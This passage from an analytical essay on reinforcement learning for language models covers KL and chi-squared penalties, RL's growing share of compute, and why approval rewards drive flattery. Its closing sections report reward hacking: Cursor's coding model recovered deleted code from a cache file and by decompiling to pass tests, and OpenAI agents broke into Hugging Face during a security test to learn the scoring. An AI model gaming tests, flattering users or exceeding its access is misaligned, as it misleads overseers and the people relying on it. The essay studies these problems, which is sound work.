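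Cohen and colleagues would replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps every reasonably plausible model of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If one plausible model gives zero probability to the accountant forging documents, the pessimistic imitator does too, and any system that might forge them would incur an infinite penalty. The probabilities now add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a person for help. It would ask less often as it learned, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

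### Charging more for rare behaviour

A KL penalty charges for the logarithm of how much more likely a behaviour has become. Other researchers want to charge for the ratio itself, using the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

The chi-squared penalty for making a 5% behaviour certain is 19, compared with about a billion for a one-in-a-billion behaviour. A cap on the average also restricts rare behaviours more under chi-squared than under KL. If each cap is loose enough to let the 5% behaviour reach 82%, the one-in-a-billion behaviour can reach only about 0.01% under the chi-squared cap, compared with 11% under the KL cap.

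*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two penalties. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, training with a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about $e^{R/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. The combined penalty limits this factor to roughly $1 + R/\lambda$. With $R = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

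One of their examples shows why this matters when data are scarce. A base model gives an acceptable answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two unusual answers 5% of the time, and one of these is excellent, worth 1, while the other is worthless. The remaining 40% of its answers are also worthless. The raters never see either unusual answer, so the reward model has no data on them, and it wrongly scores the worthless one as the excellent one. After training with the KL penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, the model gives the worthless unusual answer 94% of the time, and average quality falls from 0.30 to 0.03. With the combined penalty, it gives that answer only about 26% of the time, and average quality rises from 0.30 to 0.36 because it gives the acceptable answer more often. With the KL penalty alone, a larger $\lambda$ would reduce the damage, but Huang and colleagues prove that in cases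 like this no $\lambda$ does well, since a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimization also prevents most of the improvement.

The combined penalty protects against mistakes about answers that the raters rarely saw, so it does little to limit flattery, which they see all the time. If the base model reassures half of its clients, an advantage of 0.5 for reassurance raises that share to 99% under the KL penalty and to 96% under the combined one.

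Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee for proxies in general. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and true quality across the base model's behaviour. Then, measuring both gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{gain in quality} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 4, true quality must rise by at least 1 standard deviation. If the divergence is 16 instead, the lower bound is negative, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee also requires a positive correlation. When raters can't check the work, their approval may have little to do with its quality even before training begins, and no penalty can correct that.

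Laidlaw and colleagues compared the KL and chi-squared penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The base model scored 16.37, and a model trained without a penalty scored 9.16. At the best setting for each penalty, models trained with the KL penalty scored 16.81 and those trained with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94. Using either penalty made far more difference than the choice between them, although the chi-squared results also varied less from run to run.

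The choice mattered more in tasks with many steps. One simulated agent gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and its proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's at each step took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range over time. A penalty on differences in actions failed to improve on the base policy. A penalty on differences in the states the agent reached worked much better, even when it used KL divergence. An accounting assistant that worked on a client's books for months could have a similar problem, because many slightly generous judgements can add up to seriously wrong accounts.

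### Which developers still use a penalty

The KL penalty is still standard in training on human preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximizes only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Use of the KL penalty varies more in training on verifiable rewards.

*DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe for reasoning models, drops the penalty. It says that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so restricting that movement is unnecessary. It also replaces the reward model with a check on the final answer, which leaves fewer errors for a penalty to guard against. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long reasoning, follows *DAPO* in omitting the penalty.

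Dropping the penalty can have side effects. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, they did better on reasoning tasks at most stages of training but worse on general benchmarks, apparently because they lost some of what they had learned earlier. Their reasoning also gradually got worse during training.

Cursor has kept a form of KL regularization for its coding model, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company measures the divergence. A training run can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from samples. If $r$ is the reference model's probability for a sampled response divided by the trained model's, a common estimate is $(r-1) - \ln r$. This works well while the models are similar, but a response that the reference model is 1,000 times more likely to give contributes 992, and a few such samples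 can outweigh the rest. Cursor uses $-\ln r$, which is about −7 for the same response. The company also stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation, because this greatly magnified small differences in behaviour in groups where every answer was equally correct. This change removes one way a tiny preference can become a settled habit.

Other developers keep a penalty but move the reference model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies resetting the reference to the current policy after each round. In the ideal case, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$ again, so $m$ rounds with penalty $\lambda$ give the same result as one round with penalty $\lambda/m$. With $\lambda = 1$ and an advantage of 0.5 for reassurance, the first round raises its probability from 5% to 8%, and ten rounds raise it to 89%. The penalty therefore slows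 the model's change without limiting the total. *What Broke & Why* warns that resets weaken the link to the base model. It advises developers who want that link to keep the reference fixed and either strengthen the penalty or stop training earlier. It also describes runs in which reward rose steadily while scores on separate tests fell, typically between steps 100 and 300.

When developers do keep a fixed reference, the penalty is often very weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical value for verifiable rewards and treats a value of 1 as a stress test. If success earns one point more than failure, a penalty of 0.04 multiplies the odds of success by $e^{25}$ at the optimum, which is enough to raise a behaviour's probability from one in a billion to 99%. *What Broke & Why* recommends a minimum of 0.001. At that value, a reward advantage of only about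 0.02 would make the same behaviour as likely as not. These values are hard to compare exactly because recipes scale their rewards differently. Such a penalty may well keep training stable and help a model retain what it knew. But if a model trained this way never forges documents, it is more likely because it never tried forgery during training, or because training ended too soon, than because of the penalty.

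Cohen and colleagues had a related problem with fixed penalties. Once their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to stop the strategy also kept the agent from learning anything, so they used a cap instead. This suggests that a developer can't safely set a fixed penalty without knowing how much reward the worst strategies will earn, though it doesn't show that no fixed penalty could work.

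### Habits, precedents and professional norms

People also find it hard to depart from how they have always behaved. An auditor who has worked carefully for twenty years would find it strange and frightening to forge a document, but could easily add a friendly sentence to a report. A KL penalty restrains a model in roughly the same way, and it has the same weakness, because it does little to prevent the kinds of dishonesty that are already habitual.

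A person's point of comparison moves over time. Suppose an auditor softens 5% of unwelcome findings, and the odds of softening one double every year. After five years, the auditor softens 63%. The change from one year to the next is never larger than 0.06 nats, and a colleague who compared this year's reports with last year's might not notice anything. The change from the first year is 1.2 nats. So habit is more like a penalty whose reference is reset often than one with a fixed reference. It slows people down, but it doesn't stop a long drift in one direction.

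Professional standards are closer to a fixed reference. When a client sues for negligence, courts commonly ask what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done, and the answer doesn't change when one auditor gradually becomes careless. Standards can also treat equally unusual actions differently, which a KL penalty can't. An auditor may never have forged an invoice or resigned over a client's fraud. The standards forbid the forgery and may sometimes require the resignation, while a penalty based on rarity discourages both.

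Precedent can also work against honesty. An auditor who has approved the same doubtful revenue for three years will find it harder to object in the fourth, because objecting raises the question of why they didn't do so earlier. Similarly, if a base model usually reassures clients, the penalty makes that habit harder to train away.

The comparison still gives the argument from professionals some support. A base model learns largely from human writing, much of it by people who took their work seriously, and a penalty that keeps a model near that starting point preserves some of what it learned from them. The support is strongest in ordinary situations, where the base model imitates a competent professional well and raters only mildly prefer anything worse. It is weaker in unfamiliar situations, where the imitation is least reliable, and for the small dishonesties that professionals themselves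 commit. For example, an accountant with the base model's habits would probably refuse to invent an invoice, but would probably also tell a client that weak figures looked healthy.

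## How much reinforcement learning is done, and how much of it rewards approval

Developers could also weaken selection for approval by doing less reinforcement learning. Some people think reinforcement learning already hardly matters, either because it makes up a small share of training or because each episode teaches the model little.

### From under 2% to most of the compute

In 2022, reinforcement learning was a small share of training. OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, on top of GPT-3, which had learned to predict text in a first stage called pretraining. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that OpenAI had the model imitate written demonstrations before the usual RLHF steps. By OpenAI's figures, the reinforcement learning took about 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3.

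Companies have published less since then. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests, as an illustration, that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 10% to that of o3, which used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He also reproduces a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which seems to show reinforcement learning using as much compute as pretraining.

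Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning for its coding model 20 times further on the same pretrained model. Cursor said that post-training, which is all training after pretraining, used more compute than pretraining the base model.

The most recent estimates, which Lambert reproduces, come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They cover all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing combined, including serving customers. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of the total, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

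| When | Model or company | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 1.6% |
| 2024 | o1 | about 1% (Ord's illustration) |
| 2025 | o3 | about 10% (Ord's illustration) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about equal |
| 2026 | Composer 1.5 | more than 100%, counting all post-training |
| Late 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | about 800%, counting all post-training and experiments |

The last row isn't comparable with the others, because companies use most of their research computing for things other than the models they release. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6%. Much of the 55% may therefore have gone to experiments and to models that the companies won't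 release.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, since the model spends much of its time writing answers. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining runs at 15–35% of a chip's top speed and reinforcement learning at 5–20%. At 25% and 10%, if both stages used the chips for the same amount of time, pretraining would do 71% of the arithmetic and reinforcement learning 29%. With the same correction, the late 2026 estimate still gives post-training about three times as much arithmetic as pretraining. So the claim that reinforcement learning is a small share of training is out of date, though it was true of InstructGPT and probably of o1.

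### What a small share can do

Reinforcement learning could have a large effect on a model even when it was a small share of training. SemiAnalysis reports in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has since published numbers that support this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the piece, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5, the product of a much larger pretraining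 run, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. If Ord's illustration is roughly right, reinforcement learning worth about 1% of pretraining raised the score by more than that larger run did. (Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.)

A percentage also doesn't show growth in the total. A developer could promise never to exceed 1% and still do more reinforcement learning every year as pretraining runs grow. One per cent of the roughly $10^{25}$ operations that Ord gives for a recent pretraining run is about 19 times the compute used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

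Compute is also a poor measure of the number of episodes. Lambert shows data from Microsoft on a million attempts from a single day of training. The median attempt lasted 2 minutes for following instructions and 93 minutes for software engineering. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its training time on 2-minute advice tasks scored by approval and 95% on 93-minute software tasks. About 71% of the episodes will then reward approval. So a model trained mostly on coding, as measured by compute, may still be rewarded often for pleasing people.

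Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, looked at how developers should divide compute between the two stages. A full comparison on commercial models would be far too expensive, so they trained small models on chess. The models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then imitated examples of reasoning, then did reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Within the range they studied, a model's success rate $R$ after reinforcement learning with compute $C$ followed

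$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + B\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $B$ is the constant gain from each tenfold increase in $C$. Models with a lower pretraining loss had a higher $R_{\text{ref}}$, and those trained on more games had a larger $B$. The best share for reinforcement learning therefore rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These shares come from a fitted curve for chess. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, pretraining had similar effects on the later gains.

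If the pattern holds for larger models, developers will have a reason to spend a larger share of training on reinforcement learning as models grow, and the same amount of it will change a well-pretrained model more than a poorly pretrained one. The study used exact rewards for solving puzzles, so it doesn't show how quickly models learn to please raters.

### A limit on the wrong stage

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed in November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that a limit on loss doesn't account for what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, for example, would have reached such a limit before the more capable o3.

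He also warns that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is evidence that badly designed rewards can do harm at a leading company, but it doesn't show how that risk compares with the risk of further pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also points out that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

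Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favour the limit as one part of a wider agreement. But they think it plausible that post-training alone would be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also note that a company could make a capable model score badly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. For example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing one. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

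A limit on reinforcement learning would need its own measure. If that measure were compute, companies could still get more out of each episode. Kaplan instead wants companies to track loss along with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these shows how strongly a company selects for approval.

### One bit per episode

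Someone could accept all this and still argue that reinforcement learning is too inefficient to change a model much. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an earlier essay by Ord from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the best case for this. During pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write for a very long time and then learn only whether it passed.

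If the model passes with probability $s$, the average information in the verdict is

$$H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

This peaks at one bit when $s$ is one half. When $s$ is 99%, it is only 0.08 bits, because a pass was almost certain. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical length for a long chain of reasoning in early reasoning models, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of the information per token that pretraining provides.

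He cautions that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Developers can make an episode convey more than a pass or a fail by giving partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The information also differs in value, because whether a piece of work succeeded nearly always matters, while much of pretraining consists of details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

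One bit is quite a lot for a habit the model already has. Suppose the accounting assistant reassures clients in 5% of episodes and passes in exactly those episodes. Singling out this behaviour takes $\log_2(1/0.05)$, or about 4.3 bits (the 3 nats of the last section). Each verdict carries 0.29 bits on average, so 15 episodes could in principle provide enough information.

Learning the one-in-a-billion forgery takes only about 30 bits in total, but the model would need around a billion episodes to get them. Each verdict is almost always a predictable failure, so it carries only about 0.00000003 bits. Scarce information therefore protects against elaborate new strategies mainly because the model so rarely tries them, not because they take so many bits to describe.

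Raters are less consistent than this imaginary check. If they prefer reassurance only 52.5% of the time, each comparison provides at most 0.0018 bits about what they like, so collecting 4.3 bits takes at least about 2,400 comparisons. Real training loses much of the information, so it would need more. Still, 2,400 is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands of answers scored in the published runs.

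Approval also requires fewer tokens per verdict. A rater can compare two 500-token pieces of advice after 1,000 tokens, while one of Ord's longer tasks takes a million. The limit per token is therefore a thousand times higher for approval. Ord's argument applies most strongly to the long tasks on which developers now spend so much, and least to short answers that a rater likes or dislikes at once.

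### Getting more out of each episode

The protection against elaborate strategies weakens when training rewards their parts. If the forgery has six steps and the model takes each one time in 32, it will take all six together about one time in a billion. But if training rewarded each step separately, and made it reliable before the model went on to the next, the model would need only about 32 attempts per step, or 192 in all. Developers use partial credit to teach useful skills this way, and raters could accidentally teach deception the same way if they slightly preferred an invented figure, then an invented source, then an invented document.

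Developers are also finding ways to teach a model more with each attempt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an attempt at a coding task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that one bad command among hundreds hardly affects the final score. To correct such a mistake, Cursor inserts a hint where it occurred, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words, and Cursor trains the model towards those new probabilities without the hint. This gives the model detailed guidance about a single mistake instead of one number for the entire attempt. Cursor used this method to improve coding style and the model's communication as well as to prevent errors.

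Lambert describes another method that became common in 2026. Developers train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, then have a single student model learn from all of them. The student receives guidance on every word, so the limit of one bit per episode applies only to its teachers. If a teacher learned to flatter from a few thousand ratings, the student could copy that habit far more efficiently than the teacher learned it.

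Ord guesses that reinforcement learning has worked so well, despite the lack of information, because it teaches narrow skills very deeply. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one game, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers everything people write about. He expects models to improve most on the topics that companies train them on, with fewer surprising abilities elsewhere. This may be some protection if a company rewards approval only in, say, restaurant recommendations, but it is little protection if the company collects ratings on whatever its users ask about.

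### Does reinforcement learning run out?

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to increase much further. He compares two charts from OpenAI's launch of o1, which show the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. With 100 times as much compute for answering each question, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o1 and o3 is consistent with this estimate, as accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% when reinforcement learning increased by a factor of 10,000.

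Developers could increase reinforcement learning tenfold with little effect on total training compute while they were starting from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. In late 2025 he expected perhaps one or two more jumps before further increases would add substantially to total compute.

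Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds the comparison useful but cautions against relying on the 10,000 figure, which is based on a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. (Ord reproduces a later version of the o1 charts with numbers, which weakens that part of the objection.) The better objection is that methods improve. In one set of experiments, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the increase needed would fall from 10,000 times to 100 times. Those experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, but OpenAI also had little reason to economize when reinforcement learning was such a small part of the total cost.

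Epoch AI also disagrees about the cost of using the resulting models. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on a hard mathematics benchmark. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to get about the same score that December. At the prices of the time, the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months.

Both sides' figures measure progress on difficult mathematics, so they are weak evidence about flattery, which is easier to learn. In the experiment with the word "absolutely", 100 steps of training were enough to put it into nearly every answer. Reinforcement learning could make models agreeable long before it becomes too expensive to use for making them cleverer.

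### What the rewards measure

The reply to the argument from professionals is about approval, but most of the new reinforcement learning probably rewards something else. According to Lambert's history, the 2022 recipe used human preferences throughout. Developers added verifiable rewards in 2024, and in 2025 DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centre of the process, with preferences confined mostly to a short final stage. No leading company publishes how its training now divides between preferences and verifiable rewards, so the 55% can't be read as a figure for approval.

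A third kind of reward is also growing. Lambert notes that training now relies heavily on language models to grade answers where no automatic check exists. Developers typically give the grader a rubric, which lists things to look for. Which answers get rewarded depends on who wrote the rubric and what they knew. If someone who had read the contracts wrote "mentions that two sales have no contract", the grading is close to a verifiable check. If the rubric asks for a clear, professional and helpful answer, the grader has the same problem as the hurried rater and can judge many more answers per hour.

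A fall in approval's share of training doesn't by itself make a model less flattering. Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 steps on approval and then adds 10,000 steps on mathematics. Approval's share of the steps falls from 100% to about 1%, but the model stays as flattering as the first 100 steps made it unless the training on mathematics counteracts them. It might, since compliments don't improve a proof, but I know of no experiment that measures this.

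Verifiable rewards help where they replace approval. The result of a unit test doesn't depend on how confident the program's author sounds. Developers can also fix a flawed test and run the training again, whereas flaws in human judgement are much harder to fix. If companies replaced raters with automatic checks for tasks like checking a ledger's arithmetic, training would reward the assistant less for sounding sure of itself.

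### Passing the tests

But tests are also a proxy, and models learn to exploit them. Cursor built many of its training tasks by deleting a feature from a working program, asking the model to write it again, and using the program's tests as the reward. Composer 2.5 sometimes recovered the deleted code instead of rewriting it. In one case it found a leftover cache file, worked out the file's format and extracted part of the missing code. In another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it needed. Both methods took skill, and both passed the tests. Cursor used 25 times as many of these artificial tasks as it had for the previous version, and says that creating them at this scale can lead to unexpected cheating.

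Composer's tricks were harmless in themselves, but Anthropic had already reported in November 2025 that cheating on coding tasks during training could lead to other kinds of misconduct. Kaplan's remark about flawed environments suggests that the problem had not gone away a year later. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. The break-in is hard to explain as an attempt to please a rater, though this doesn't prove that verifiable rewards caused it.

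The chess experiments show that training can strengthen mistakes even when a model can't cheat. Shen and colleagues rewarded a model only if it found every correct move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened the model's preference for a wrong move. Presumably, habits that earned rewards on other puzzles carried over to positions where they didn't work. Training raised the chance that a model's first attempt was right but, except in the smallest models, hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right. An accounting assistant trained with flawless checks on simple ledgers could similarly grow more confident in a method that fails on complicated ones.

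So verifiable rewards weaken the worry about flattery but leave a broader worry about proxies. The two failures also call for different remedies. A flattering answer misleads the person who asked, and it may take someone with better information to notice. A rigged test result usually leaves traces in what the model did, such as the cache file it opened, and Cursor found its model's tricks with software that monitors the model as it works. Such monitoring takes a lot of compute. Lambert reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said monitoring its models' reasoning used about 20% as much compute as running those models.
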